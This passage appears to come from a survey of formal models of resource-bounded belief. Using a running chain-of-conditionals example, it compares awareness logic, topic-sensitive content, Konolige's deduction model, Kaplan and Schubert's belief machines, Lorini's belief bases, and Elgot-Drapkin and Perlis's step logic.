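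But explicit belief in this sense is still closed under a logic, though a weaker one. As soon as the agent believes p1, it believes "p1 or q" for every sentence q, so it has infinitely many explicit beliefs. The program with room for fifteen sentences can't store them all, though it could produce any of them on request. In the chain example, any situation that supports the ten stored sentences must either support p10 or make at least one of p1 to p9 both true and false. So the agent explicitly believes, from the outset, the long sentence "either one of p1 to p9 is both true and false, or p10". Someone checking that this follows would have to go through all nine links. The agent believes it without doing so, yet may lack p2, which is a single step away. I find it hard to think of a person or a program that would naturally arrive at the long sentence before p2.

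### Awareness as a filter

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern put forward a simpler design in 1988. They kept ordinary possible worlds and gave the agent, in each world w, an awareness set A(w), which contains the sentences it is aware of there. Write I for implicit belief, as defined by Hintikka's clause, and E for explicit belief. Then, for any sentence φ:

Eφ is true in w if and only if Iφ is true in w and φ ∈ A(w).

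The awareness set works as a filter. If it contains only the ten stored sentences of the chain example, the agent explicitly believes only those ten. If the modeller adds p10 to the set, the agent explicitly believes p10 at once, even if p2 to p9 are still missing.

Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis, who designed agents that reason step by step, objected that leaving p10 out of the awareness set blocks the conclusion, but nothing explains why it is left out. This is a good objection, since the program lacks p10 at the start because it hasn't yet applied modus ponens nine times, and the awareness set doesn't record this. Halpern and Pucella accept that anyone who uses such a model "must explain where the awareness function is coming from", and they ask for the same explanation of the lists in impossible worlds.

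One explanation is that the agent lacks a concept, which is how economists mostly use awareness. Someone considering the possible outcomes of a military attack may never have thought of one of them, and then she cannot believe anything about it. The modeller picks the atomic sentences that the agent is aware of, and the agent is aware of a longer sentence exactly when it is aware of every atomic sentence in it. This rule is clear and useful, but it gives the wrong answer in the chain example. An agent that explicitly believes the ten stored sentences must be aware of p1 to p10, because those sentences mention all of them. Since the agent is aware of p10 and implicitly believes it, it also explicitly believes it. In general, the agent still explicitly believes every consequence of its beliefs that it has the vocabulary to express.

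Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, found a further fault in the filter. In their example, two students take a geometry exam with the question "Is angle x 30 degrees?" Both have learned the three facts needed for the proof, and both implicitly know the answer. Student a has all three facts in mind. Student b is not aware of the second, that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two opposite interior angles, so she can't reach an intermediate result in the proof. She is aware of the answer, because the question mentions it. On Fagin and Halpern's definition, she therefore explicitly knows that the angle is 30 degrees, although she can't complete the proof.

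Kubono and Tojo change the definition so that b's unawareness of p3 affects which worlds she can tell apart. Two worlds look the same to an agent if they differ only in atomic sentences that she is not aware of. In their model, every atomic sentence is true in the actual world w. World v differs from w only in that p3 is false, so b cannot tell v from w. The proof fails in v, and nothing there rules out a third world u, where the angle is not 30 degrees. Under the new definition, an agent explicitly knows a sentence if she is aware of it and it is true in every world she can reach from the actual one. She can take any number of steps, each to a world that looks the same to her or to one that is not ruled out. Student b can reach u through v, so she does not know the answer. Student a can tell w from v and does know it.

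This improves on the filter, because awareness of the conclusion no longer makes up for being unaware of a step in the argument. If an agent implicitly knew all ten sentences of the chain example but could not form any thought about p5, it could lack explicit knowledge of p10 under the new definition, but not under the old one. The program in the chain example, however, explicitly knows the ten stored sentences and is aware of all the letters in them. In Kubono and Tojo's logic, an agent explicitly knows every consequence of its explicit knowledge that it is aware of, so the program again knows p10 from the start. Kubono and Tojo say that they do not aim to cover a chess player who knows the rules but overlooks a checkmate because there are too many moves to search.

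Their agents also have strong powers of introspection. If an agent explicitly knows a sentence, it explicitly knows that it does. If it is aware of a sentence but does not explicitly know it, it explicitly knows that it does not. Kubono and Tojo concede that their logic hardly addresses the complaint that such powers are unrealistic, and explain that they wanted to isolate awareness from other limitations. The second power can require a great deal of computation from a bounded agent, because the agent may have to search through everything that follows from what it knows to establish that something does not.

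### The topic of a sentence

These designs all start from a limitation of the agent. Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019), in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, instead ask what else any agent, however clever or dull, must know if she knows certain things, simply because of what knowledge is and what the sentences mean. They require an answer on which knowledge is not closed under entailment but still has some logic of its own, since nobody can know that Jones and Smith are both late without knowing that Jones is late.

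The lower limit rules out theories, such as those using unrestricted lists, on which an agent's knowledge can be any set of sentences. One could allow only certain sets, but Hawke and colleagues argue that such restrictions either look arbitrary or conflict with the idea that knowledge is as fine-grained as language. Levesque's explicit belief falls between the two limits.

Hawke and colleagues also criticise the division into explicit and implicit knowledge. If explicit knowledge has hardly any logic, then someone could know that Jones is horrendously late without knowing that Jones is late, just because they have not made the inference. Hawke and colleagues think this is impossible, because the second claim is part of what the first says. They also object that implicit knowledge includes too much. Beth knows Theorem 1 because a reliable tutor told her. A professor, also usually reliable,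 has wrongly told her that Theorem 2 is true. After long work she proves that the two theorems are inconsistent, reasonably concludes that her tutor may have been mistaken, and stops believing Theorem 1. In a standard model she implicitly knew all along that Theorem 2 was false and only needed to draw the conclusion. In the story, she loses her knowledge of Theorem 1 by reasoning and never comes to know that Theorem 2 is false.

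The story is persuasive. It counts against awareness logic, and also against any account that describes implicit beliefs as those an agent would reach with enough time, because such an account assumes that the agent will keep its premises while it reasons.

Their own proposal is that the content of a sentence has two components, the set of worlds where it is true and its topic, or what it is about. "2 + 2 = 4" and "equilateral triangles are equiangular" are true in the same worlds but have different topics. One content includes another if it entails the other and covers its topic, and whoever knows a content knows every content it includes. This explains why someone can know that 113 guests came to a ball without knowing that the number of guests was prime. Hawke and colleagues combine this proposal with two further explanations: knowledge comes in fragments, as Stalnaker thought, and new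 knowledge can undermine old.

Neither fragments nor topics help with the chain example if the agent knows the ten sentences as a single conjunction. That conjunction entails p10 and its topic covers the topic of p10, so by the definition of inclusion, p10 is already part of what the agent knows. The same holds for a chain of a million links, since someone who has just read all the conditionals knows what they are about.

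*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* applies topics to ignorance. The paper restates omniscience as the claim that an agent who is not ignorant of something is not ignorant of any of its consequences, and examines three versions: closure under implication, freedom from ignorance about logical truths, and closure under equivalence. It tests them on three kinds of ignorance: not knowing whether something is true, not knowing a truth, and believing the opposite of a truth.

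In standard possible-worlds models, closure under implication fails for all three kinds of ignorance. An agent is never ignorant whether "p and not p" is true, since it is false in every world. This contradiction implies every q, yet the agent may be ignorant whether q. The failure is not very encouraging, because the agent still knows the consequences of the truths it knows. Freedom from ignorance about logical truths holds for the first two kinds but fails for the third, and closure under equivalence holds for all three.

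Once the models include topics, all three versions fail for every kind of ignorance. The example, adapted from Stalnaker, is King William III of England, who knew that England could avoid a war with France but had no concept of nuclear war. Let p be "England can avoid war with France" and q be "England can avoid nuclear war with France". Then p is equivalent to "p and (q or not q)", but William is ignorant of whether the longer sentence is true because he does not grasp its topic. Adding topics handles William's case well, but it makes no difference to the program in the chain example, because an agent that grasps the topics of all ten stored sentences also grasps the topic of p10.

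### When the repairs are interchangeable

Halpern and Pucella compare four approaches: impossible worlds, awareness, a list of known sentences for each world, and algorithmic knowledge, in which the agent knows whatever a given algorithm answers "yes" to. They begin with a known theorem. For any finite set of sentences and any consistent description of the facts, each approach has a model in which the description is true and the agent knows exactly the sentences in the set.

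To prove this for the list, one writes down the chosen sentences; for the algorithm, one has it answer "yes" only to those. For impossible worlds, the agent considers a single world possible, an impossible one where exactly the chosen sentences are true. For awareness, the agent considers no world possible, so it implicitly knows everything, but its awareness set contains only the chosen sentences, which limits its explicit knowledge to them. Since the chosen set could be empty, or could contain A and "A implies B" without B, no general law about knowledge holds in all these models. The only valid sentences are those of ordinary propositional logic, with "the agent knows A" treated as an atomic sentence.

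The equivalence no longer holds if the agent must consider at least one ordinary world possible. The agent then cannot know a contradiction with either awareness or impossible worlds. These two approaches also differ from each other. With impossible worlds, an agent that knows that it knows p must know p. In an awareness model, it may be aware of "I know p" without being aware of p, in which case it knows that it knows p but does not know p.

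Probability makes the gap much wider, because it has to be spread over at least one world. An awareness set limits what the agent knows but has no effect on these probabilities, so equivalent sentences always get the same probability, and if the ten stored sentences of the chain example all have probability 1, so does p10. A model with impossible worlds can instead give probability 0.7 to an ordinary world where p1 to p10 are all true, and 0.3 to the impossible world that lists only the ten stored sentences. Each stored sentence then has probability 1 and p10 has probability 0.7, which looks like a fair picture of somebody who has not yet followed the chain to the end. But "not p10" is true in neither world and has probability 0, so the probabilities of p10 and its negation add up to 0.7 instead of 1. Halpern and Pucella show that in such models the only remaining constraint on the probability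 of a single sentence is that it lies between 0 and 1.

They advise choosing according to where the agent's ignorance comes from. Awareness suits an agent that lacks a concept, while impossible worlds suit one with a mistaken picture of the situation, like Alice with her number. Impossible worlds also represent the agent's own view better than an awareness set, which belongs to the modeller. If the agent cannot compute the answer, the choice depends on what the modeller knows about the computation. Suppose Alice wonders whether an eavesdropper, Eve, has decrypted a message. If Alice has no idea what method Eve uses, she can consider some worlds where Eve is aware of the contents and others where she isn't, and assign probabilities to them. If the modeller knows the method, it makes more sense to include the algorithm in the model.

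This advice favours modelling the program with the ten sentences as an algorithm, because we know exactly what it does and it lacks p10 only because it has not run long enough. A modeller could still describe it with an awareness set for each second, starting with the ten stored sentences and adding p2, then p3, and so on until p10 is added after nine seconds. Each set would be correct. But the same kind of model could just as easily describe a program that added p10 first and p2 last, because nothing in the model connects one second's set with the next.

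## Belief as stored sentences and inference rules: the deduction model, from 1983

The program's own rule, modus ponens, connects its memory at one second with its memory at the next. In *A Deductive Model of Belief* (1983), the computer scientist Kurt Konolige made such rules part of the definition of belief. He developed the idea in his Stanford thesis, *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics* (1984). He was modelling the AI programs of the time, which typically kept a database of facts and had a limited mechanism for drawing conclusions from it.

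An agent in the deduction model has three parts:

- a base set of sentences in the agent's internal language;
- a set of inference rules, which may be incomplete;
- a query process, which takes a sentence and tries to prove it from the base set using only those rules.

Wooldridge, in *An Abstract General Model and Logic of Resource-Bounded Believers*, restates the two conditions a rule must meet. It must have a fixed, finite number of premises, and a program must be able to compute the conclusion from them. Modus ponens meets both. A rule such as "conclude A if nothing in memory contradicts it" fails the first, because applying it requires checking the whole memory, however large.

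Write Δ for the base set and ρ for the rules. The belief set contains every sentence that has a proof from Δ by the rules in ρ:

bel(Δ, ρ) = {φ : Δ ⊢ρ φ}

To keep the model simple, Konolige's definition assumes that the query process eventually proves every sentence the agent's rules can prove. The belief set is therefore closed under those rules, though it need not be closed under logical consequence. If the rules are complete, the two closures are the same and the agent is logically omniscient, as in Hintikka's logic, but an agent with incomplete rules can lack some of the consequences of its beliefs.

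### The chain example under three sets of rules

If modus ponens is the only rule, the belief set in the chain example consists of the ten stored sentences and p2 to p10, nineteen in all. The agent believes p10 but not "p1 or q", which any of Levesque's agents would believe if it believed p1.

An agent with no rules believes only the ten stored sentences. Rules other than modus ponens may not let it derive p2. For example, an agent that can only join sentences with "and" has infinitely many beliefs, but p2 is not one of them.

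An agent that can follow at most three links is harder to describe. A single rule that covers three links at once, leading from A, "A implies B", "B implies C" and "C implies D" to D, does not impose this limit, because each conclusion joins the belief set and the rule can then apply to it. The agent derives p4, then p7, then p10, but none of the letters in between.

To stop at p4, the agent has to keep count of its inferences. Kaplan and Schubert discuss a device that Konolige suggested for this, which attaches a depth D(k) to every sentence. From "D(k) and A" and "D(l) and (A implies B)", the agent may infer "D(k + l + 1) and B", as long as k + l + 1 does not exceed some limit. If the limit is 3 and the stored sentences have depth 0, then p2 has depth 1, p3 has depth 2 and p4 has depth 3. The agent cannot derive p5, because its depth would be 4.

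Kaplan and Schubert object that this rule does not fit Konolige's own semantics, which allows only sound rules. D(1) doesn't follow from D(0) on any ordinary reading, since the numbers record the history of a derivation and the agent's sentences are supposed to be about the world. The language also includes meaningless sentences such as "D(5) and p1 and D(8)". An agent that can both split and join conjunctions can also defeat the device by resetting the count. It gets D(0) from a stored sentence and p4 from "D(3) and p4", then joins them to form "D(0) and p4". Two such resets let it derive p10.

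### Running another agent's rules

The deduction model gives a simple account of how one agent reasons about another. Suppose Alice's base set contains "Bob believes p1" and nine sentences that attribute the conditionals to him. To find out whether Bob believes p10, Alice removes "Bob believes" from the ten sentences and applies Bob's rules to what remains. If his rules include modus ponens, she derives p10 and concludes that Bob believes it. If he has no rules, she derives nothing new. This is simulative reasoning, which Konolige called attachment.

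The model handles nested beliefs by running one agent's rules inside another's. To find out whether Alice believes that Bob believes p10, a modeller runs Alice's rules on her base set, and one step of that run is a run of Bob's rules. Each level uses the rules of the agent simulated there, so the model can represent a careful reasoner's beliefs about a careless one. Hintikka's logic cannot represent this difference because it gives all agents the same unlimited powers of inference.

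Alice rarely knows everything that Bob has stored. If his rules derive p10 from the sentences she knows about, she can still conclude that he believes it, because further sentences cannot undo a proof. But if his rules don't derive p10 from those sentences, she can't conclude that he lacks the belief, since he could have learned p10 from somebody else. To conclude that, she must also assume that the sentences she knows about are the only ones Bob has stored. Konolige worked out a theory of such cases under the name "circumscriptive ignorance".

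### Incomplete rules and the cost of using them

Wooldridge wrote in 1995 that the deduction model's most significant problem is that incomplete proof is in general "still too strong to represent resource-bounded reasoners". An agent with fewer inference rules has fewer beliefs, but it still holds all of them from the outset. An agent with modus ponens believes p10 as soon as it has the ten sentences, and it would believe the last letter of a million-link chain just as soon.

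Cole's factorisation of 2^67 − 1 is an awkward case for the deduction model, because no choice of ordinary rules lets him verify the answer easily and still have to search for it. If he had the rules for multiplication, the model implies, as Stalnaker's account does, that he believed the answer before he began his search. If he lacked them, he could not have checked the product on the blackboard. The same difficulty arises for the chess player Konolige wanted to describe, who knows the rules of the game but cannot search every line of play before moving. A player who can look one move ahead from any position can do so again from the next, so in the deduction model he already believes whatever a complete search would show.

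Wooldridge's proposal replaces the rules with a relation between sets of sentences and single sentences. The modeller first lists every belief state the agent could be in. A set of sentences Γ is related to a sentence φ if the agent believes φ in every listed state where it believes all of Γ. An observer who knows that the agent believes all of Γ can then safely predict that it also believes φ.

If a program only ever receives the ten sentences of the chain example and then applies modus ponens once a second, the list contains ten states, one for the start and one after each step. The ten stored sentences are not related to p2, because the program has them at the start without p2. But p4 is related to p3, because the program never has p4 without already having p3. This describes the program correctly, although p3 doesn't follow logically from p4. Wooldridge shows that the relation can represent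 any agent in Konolige's model, but the modeller has to know in advance which states the program can reach, and the relation does not include when it reaches them.

### Kaplan and Schubert's belief machines

Kaplan and Schubert kept the idea that belief depends on inference but let the inference be any computation that is sure to finish. Each agent has a belief machine, which has a set of possible states, an initial state S₀ and two operations:

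- TELL(S, φ) is the state that the machine enters when it is in state S and receives the sentence φ;
- ASK(S, φ) is the machine's answer, yes or no, to the question whether φ.

An agent believes φ exactly when its machine would answer yes when asked whether φ. The machine takes in sentences and answers questions about sentences, but it may store the information in any form, such as maps or graphs. It may also reject a sentence it receives. ASK alone resembles the algorithmic knowledge that Halpern and Pucella compared with other designs. TELL adds an account of how the agent reached its present state.

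The machine covers only the inferences that an agent makes automatically. Kaplan and Schubert argue that somebody who believes that Fido is a terrier and that terriers are dogs clearly also believes that Fido is a dog, although many logics of explicit belief cannot predict this. Inferences that take conscious effort happen outside the machine. When the agent has worked something out, it TELLs the machine the result, and the agent's beliefs change.

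One of their examples is a machine that stores clauses, or sets of alternatives, in the order it learned them. It checks a question against the stored clauses much as a program built on Levesque's logic would, so in the chain example it answers no to p2. Unlike a set of rules, the machine can also discard beliefs. If it has learned p and later q, and then receives "not p or not q", it detects the conflict and discards p, the older of the two. In the deduction model, an agent can learn something only by adding it to the base set, so an agent that receives contradictory information has contradictory beliefs.

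### When simulation is sound

Konolige's Alice ran Bob's rules. Kaplan and Schubert assume that all agents have the same kind of machine and differ only in what they have learned, as identically built robots would. An observer can then use a fresh copy of her own machine. She TELLs it the sentences that she knows Alice believes, ASKs it about ψ and, if it answers yes, concludes that Alice believes ψ. To state when this inference is sound, they need one more term. A machine accepts a sentence monotonically if it comes to believe the sentence and gives up none of its earlier beliefs. The inference is sound for any machine that meets three constraints:

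- **Closure.** TELLing the machine something it already believes does not change what it believes.
- **Finite basis.** Whatever state the machine is in, a fresh machine could reach the same beliefs by monotonically accepting some finite list of sentences.
- **Commutativity.** If the machine monotonically accepts a list of sentences, it also accepts them monotonically in any other order and ends up with the same beliefs.

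The proof is short. Suppose Alice believes the sentences A₁ to Aₙ, and possibly much else.

1. By the finite basis constraint, there is a list L of sentences that gives a fresh machine exactly Alice's beliefs.
2. TELL that machine A₁ to Aₙ as well. It already believes them, so by the closure constraint its beliefs stay the same.
3. By commutativity, a fresh machine that receives A₁ to Aₙ first and L afterwards also ends up with Alice's beliefs.
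4. Receiving L removes no beliefs, so whatever the machine believed after A₁ to Aₙ alone is among Alice's beliefs.

A program that always stops after three applications of modus ponens shows why closure matters. Given the ten sentences of the chain example, it answers yes to p2, p3 and p4 and no to p5. If it is then given p4 through TELL, it can start from p4 and reach p7, so its beliefs change even though it already believed p4. This can mislead an observer who knows that Alice believes p4 and the conditionals. If the observer TELLs these sentences to her own copy of the program, it answers yes to p7, and she wrongly concludes that Alice, who stopped at p4, believes p7.

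Sound simulation also has a drawback. Suppose a machine that receives just A and "A implies B" always answers yes to B, as the Fido example suggests it should. If an agent with such a machine believes the ten sentences, she believes p1 and the first conditional, so by the theorem she believes p2. She also believes the second conditional, so she believes p3, and the same argument leads to p10, or to the end of a chain with a million links. A machine that meets the three constraints must therefore either miss some one-step inferences or complete every chain of them at once. The clause machine misses some, and although its owner can work out p2 by reflection and TELL the machine, then do the same for p3, the model does not determine whether she does this or how long it takes.

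According to Kaplan and Schubert, a different form of simulation, proposed by the AI researcher Andrew Haas, does not need the closure constraint. It adds the requirement that the observer know the agent has begun trying to decide whether ψ is true. If a simulation of the agent's reasoning then proves ψ from the agent's beliefs, the observer may conclude that the agent believes ψ. The added requirement is sensible, since people often fail to draw a conclusion because the question has not occurred to them. But an observer may have no way of knowing which questions have occurred to someone else.

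Simulation also fails for machines that draw conclusions from the absence of a belief. Suppose a machine answers yes to "I do not believe q" whenever it would answer no to q. An observer who knows only that Alice believes p1 TELLs p1 to a copy of Alice's machine. The copy answers yes to "I do not believe q", even though Alice may have learned q as well. More generally, a machine that draws tentative conclusions and withdraws them when it receives more information cannot meet both the finite basis and the commutativity constraints. Simulation can still serve as a rule of thumb in such cases, as it can when the two agents' machines are similar but not identical.

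### Rules and machines compared

If the agent's rules are a complete set for first-order logic, no program can decide for every sentence whether it belongs to the belief set. A search that has not found a proof may find one later or run forever. Kaplan and Schubert rule out such agents because ASK must always return an answer. They also observe that few real programs apply their rules exhaustively. A control mechanism usually determines which rule to apply next and when to stop. If a deduction structure describes such a program at all, the structure's rules have to combine the program's rules with its control mechanism.

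They also prove that some belief machines have no equivalent in Konolige's model as he defined it. They construct a machine that meets all their constraints and never rejects a sentence, and they pair its sentences with computer programs. After receiving one sentence, the machine has finitely many beliefs if the paired program runs forever and infinitely many if it stops. If a finite set of Konolige's rules produced the same beliefs, one could apply the rules to each sentence until they yielded nothing new, and so list all the programs that run forever. Alan Turing's work on computability implies that nobody can compile such a list.

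The two models agree again if an agent may have infinitely many rules. For any machine that meets the closure and commutativity constraints and never rejects a sentence, one can write a separate rule from each possible base set to each conclusion the machine would draw from it. These rules only record the machine's answers and don't explain how it reaches them.

Konolige's logic has a completeness theorem that holds for any choice of inference rules, but the theorem relies on agents that may store infinitely many sentences. Kaplan and Schubert allow only finitely many, and they prove that for some machines no complete set of rules for reasoning about the agents can exist. One such machine only repeats what it has received. An agent with this machine can believe of everything in the world that it is P only if the world contains finitely many things, because the agent needs a separate stored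 sentence for each. A complete proof system for this logic would therefore give a general method for deciding whether a theory can be true in a finite world, and no such method exists. Kaplan and Schubert do prove completeness for a restricted language that excludes claims of the form "everything is such that the agent believes it to be P".

### Lorini's belief bases

Possible worlds are still a convenient way to describe what follows from an agent's beliefs, and Emiliano Lorini's *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (2018) combines them with stored sentences. He objects that in Hintikka's models the modeller stipulates which worlds an agent considers possible. In Lorini's models, the agent's stored sentences determine those worlds.

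A state B consists of one belief base for each agent, B₁ to Bₙ, and a list of the atomic sentences that are true. A belief base is a set of sentences, which may be about the world or about what agents explicitly believe. The definitions are:

- agent i explicitly believes α in state B if α is in Bᵢ;
- agent i considers state B′ possible in state B if every sentence in Bᵢ is true in B′;
- agent i implicitly believes φ if φ is true in every state that i considers possible and that is compatible with the common ground.

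In *Exploiting Belief Bases for Building Rich Epistemic Structures* (2019), an agent's belief base contains its private information, and the common ground contains the public information, which is what the agents commonly believe.

In Lorini's example, agent 1 has stored p and "agent 2 explicitly believes p", and agent 2 has stored only p. The common ground is that p implies q. Neither agent explicitly believes q, but both implicitly believe it, because q is true in every state where p is true and the common ground holds. Agent 1 also implicitly believes that agent 2 implicitly believes q, because every state agent 1 considers possible includes a belief base for agent 2 that contains p.

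Explicit belief obeys none of the seven closure principles that Jago separates, because a belief base can contain one sentence without containing any other. Lorini points out two differences from earlier logics. His agents, unlike Levesque's, can explicitly believe two sentences without explicitly believing their conjunction. They can also explicitly believe a sentence without explicitly believing every equivalent one, which is impossible in a logic of divided minds that Fagin and Halpern published alongside their awareness logic. They can even explicitly believe a conjunction without explicitly believing either part, which Hawke and colleagues would not accept.

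Implicit belief is closed under logical consequence, as in Hintikka's logic, and an agent implicitly believes everything it explicitly believes. Lorini also requires that every agent consider at least one state possible. This rules out the program that stores "not p10" along with the ten sentences of the chain example, because no state makes all eleven true. Without this requirement, the program implicitly believes everything.

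Lorini proves that his logic translates into Fagin and Halpern's awareness logic. The translation leaves implicit belief unchanged and replaces explicit belief with implicit belief plus awareness, and a sentence is satisfiable in his logic exactly when its translation is satisfiable in theirs. He concludes that satisfiability in his logic is PSPACE-complete, as it is in awareness logic. One step in the proof shows why deriving the worlds from stored sentences adds no new laws. In a finite model, the agent's sentences may be true in all the worlds it considers possible but also in some others. Lorini then chooses an atomic sentence that appears nowhere else, makes it true in exactly the worlds the agent considers possible, and adds it to the agent's base, so that the sentences in the base are all true in exactly those worlds.

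The advantage of belief bases is therefore practical, since a designer can specify an agent by listing its sentences, without also drawing up a set of worlds and an awareness set. Lorini and Song (2022), in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*, later computed awareness from the belief base too. *Base-based Model Checking for Multi-Agent Only Believing (long version)* (2023) compares the approach with interpreted systems, which Fagin and colleagues used to model distributed components. An agent's local state is abstract in interpreted systems but is a concrete list of sentences in the belief-base approach.

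Lorini's agents have no inference rules. In the chain example, the agent explicitly believes the ten stored sentences and implicitly believes p10, but no operation in the logic adds p2 to the belief base. Lorini planned to add operations that change a belief base, but the ones he describes revise it in response to new information. They would not let the agent infer p2 from p1 and "p1 implies p2".

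## Step logic and active logic: an agent that reasons while time passes, from 1986

The program in the chain example adds a sentence to its memory every second by inference, which Lorini's agents never do. In 1986, Jennifer Drapkin and Donald Perlis, computer scientists at the University of Maryland, proposed a kind of logic for this sort of growth in *Step-Logics*. They wanted to study the conclusions an agent has reached by a given moment, rather than all the conclusions it will ever reach. Drapkin later published as Elgot-Drapkin, and their work on step logic grew into active logic, which researchers at Maryland were still developing in 2022.

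### The final tray of conclusions

In *Reasoning Situated in Time I*, Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990) describe the theorems of an ordinary logic as dropping one by one into a "final tray of conclusions". Logicians usually ask whether a sentence is in the tray and ignore how and when it got there. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis find that earlier work on limited reasoners does the same. The agents modelled by Konolige, Levesque, and Fagin and Halpern reach fewer conclusions, but still take no time to reach them.

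Elgot-Drapkin, Miller and Perlis (1991), in *Memory, Reason, and Time*, make four complaints about this approach. First, a real reasoner may never reach a final set of conclusions, because it keeps reasoning for as long as it operates. Second, reasoning is an activity, which a theory of end results leaves out. Third, such a theory therefore also leaves out the time and memory that reasoning uses. Fourth, anyone who wants to understand intelligent systems that could exist has to look at what they do.

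The time an agent spends reasoning matters most when it has a deadline. In a stock example from artificial intelligence, Dudley must save Nell from an oncoming train, and every second he spends planning is a second he can't use to act. Drapkin and Perlis point out that he may even take too long to work out that his plan will take too long, so he has to account for the time his reasoning takes while he is still reasoning.

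Their other example has two agents, each with the rules needed to derive a conclusion C. Each works out that the other can derive C, assumes that the other has already done so, and leaves the work to the other, so neither ever derives C. This mistake is impossible in Konolige's model, since an agent that can derive C already believes it.

### A theory about the agent and the agent's own theory

Step logic always pairs two theories. The first is the modeller's theory about the agent, an ordinary, consistent first-order theory with statements of the form K(i, A), which means that the agent has the sentence A at step i. The second is the agent's own theory, which consists of the sentences and rules it reasons with. The agent's theory may be inconsistent and incomplete, and for an ordinary fallible reasoner it will be. The modeller can consistently state that the agent believes both A and "not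 A" at step 12, and can still predict what it will believe at step 13.

Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis consider adding three things to the agent's theory: a way to refer to the agent's own beliefs, a way to refer to the present time, and a way to give up beliefs. Each can be present or absent, which makes eight pairs of theories, numbered SL0 to SL7. They studied only SL0 and SL7 in detail.

The agent in SL0 has none of the three additions and derives only tautologies, sentences that are true whatever their letters mean. To keep its beliefs finite at every step, the modeller feeds it logical axioms gradually, with longer ones arriving later, and the agent eventually derives every tautology. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis mention a proof that the modeller's theory for SL0 is "analytically complete", meaning that for every step i and every sentence A in the agent's language, it proves either that the agent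 has A at step i or that it does not. But they do not think SL0 suits everyday reasoning. When they ran it on an IBM personal computer, it produced so many tautologies in the first few steps that the program slowed severely.

Three definitions fix what an agent believes at each step:

- An observation function, OBS, assigns to each step i a finite set OBS(i) of sentences that the agent receives from outside.
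- A history is a finite record that pairs the agent's belief set at each step with the observations that come in next.
- An inference function, INF, takes a history and returns the finite set of sentences that the agent believes at the following step.

The agent starts with no beliefs, so there are no 0-theorems. For any later step, the set Tᵢ of i-theorems is

Tᵢ = INF(⟨T₀, OBS(1)⟩, ⟨T₁, OBS(2)⟩, …, ⟨Tᵢ₋₁, OBS(i)⟩).

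An i-theorem is therefore a sentence that the agent believes at step i. It need not be true, and it may no longer be a theorem at step i + 1.

### The seven rules of SL7

The agent in SL7 has all three additions. At each step it applies every rule wherever it can:

| Rule | If at step i the agent has | then at step i + 1 it has |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clock | anything at all | Now(i + 1) |
| 2. Observation | anything at all | every sentence in OBS(i + 1) |
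| 3. Modus ponens | A, and "A implies B" | B |
| 4. Modus ponens for general rules | "every F is G", and "a is F" | "a is G" |
| 5. Negative introspection | a sentence with A as a part, but not A itself | ¬K(i, A), "I did not know A at step i" |
| 6. Contradiction detection | A, and "not A" | Contra(i, A, ¬A) |
| 7. Inheritance | A | A, with two exceptions |

Rule 4 also covers general rules with several conditions. Rule 7 has two exceptions. The agent does not carry over Now(i), because the time has changed, and it does not carry over A if it has just recorded that A was part of a contradiction one step earlier. Without rule 7, the agent would forget each belief after one step unless it derived or observed it again.

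Suppose the ten sentences of the chain example arrive as observations at step 1. Rule 3 gives p2 at step 2, p3 at step 3 and so on, so the agent believes p10 only from step 10 on. In Hintikka's logic, and in Konolige's model with the same rule, the agent believes p10 from the start.

### Why the agent's knowledge of itself is one step old

Negative introspection always refers to the previous step. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis explain the delay by considering an agent that tries to do without it. To report at step 5 that it does not know B at step 5, the agent must first have a complete set of beliefs for step 5 and find that B is missing. If it then adds ¬K(5, B) to that set, the set contains a belief that was not there when the agent searched it.

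Even an oracle could not put all such reports into the set at once, because infinitely many sentences are missing from any finite belief set and step logic allows only finitely many beliefs at a time. The agent in SL7 avoids both problems. It reports only on sentences that already occur as parts of its beliefs (as Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis put it, "You can't know you don't know something, if you never heard of it"), and only on what it lacked a step ago.

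This means introspection takes little computation. Kubono and Tojo's agents may need a long search to find out what they do not know, but an SL7 agent only checks whether a sentence is in a finite list. At step 6 of the chain example it correctly reports ¬K(5, p10), although p10 follows from what it believed at step 5. The agent can keep this report after it derives p10, because the report remains true.

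### The Brother problem

Robert Moore, who designed autoepistemic logic for reasoning about one's own beliefs, posed a problem about a person who thinks: "Since I don't know I have a brother, I must not." The inference relies on the assumption that if he had a brother, he would know. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis ran the problem as a computer program. Let B be "I have a brother" and let P be some sentence that implies it, such as "my parents have two sons". The agent's assumption is

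(∀x)[(Now(x) ∧ ¬K(x − 1, B)) → ¬B],

or in words, "if I did not know a moment ago that I have a brother, then I have none". In the simplest case, the agent receives this axiom and "P implies B" at step 1 and nothing afterwards.

| Step | New beliefs | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Now(1), P → B, the axiom | clock and observation |
| 2 | Now(2), ¬K(1, B), ¬K(1, ¬B), ¬K(1, P) | clock and negative introspection |
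| 3 | Now(3), ¬B, and reports of what it did not know at step 2 | the axiom applied to Now(2) and ¬K(1, B) |

At step 3 the agent believes that it has no brother. Its reports include ¬K(2, ¬B), because it had not yet reached this conclusion at step 2. If the agent also receives B at step 1, it never derives ¬K(1, B), so it cannot use the axiom to conclude that it has no brother.

In the harder case, the agent receives P at step 1 along with the other two sentences. It now has what it needs to derive B but has not yet done so.

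| Step | New beliefs | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P, P → B, the axiom | observation |
| 2 | B | modus ponens |
| 2 | ¬K(1, B) | negative introspection |
| 3 | ¬B | the axiom applied to Now(2) and ¬K(1, B) |
| 4 | Contra(3, B, ¬B) | contradiction detection |
| 5 | B, derived again | modus ponens from P and P → B |

While the agent is deriving B, it also notices that it did not have B before, and from this it concludes ¬B a step later. It holds both B and ¬B at steps 3 and 4. It records the contradiction at step 4, so it carries neither of them over to step 5. But it still has P and "P implies B", so it derives B again immediately. It can't derive ¬B again because it would need to find that it had recently lacked B, and it had B at steps 2, 3 and 4. The agent ends up correctly believing that it has a brother.

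### What happens after a contradiction

With classical rules, a single contradiction puts every sentence in the final tray, which Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis call the swamping problem. None of the seven rules leads from A and "not A" to an arbitrary sentence, and bad conclusions can spread only one step at a time. They see this as an advantage in emergencies. If Dudley notices a contradiction in his beliefs, it may be best for him to set it aside and deal with the train.

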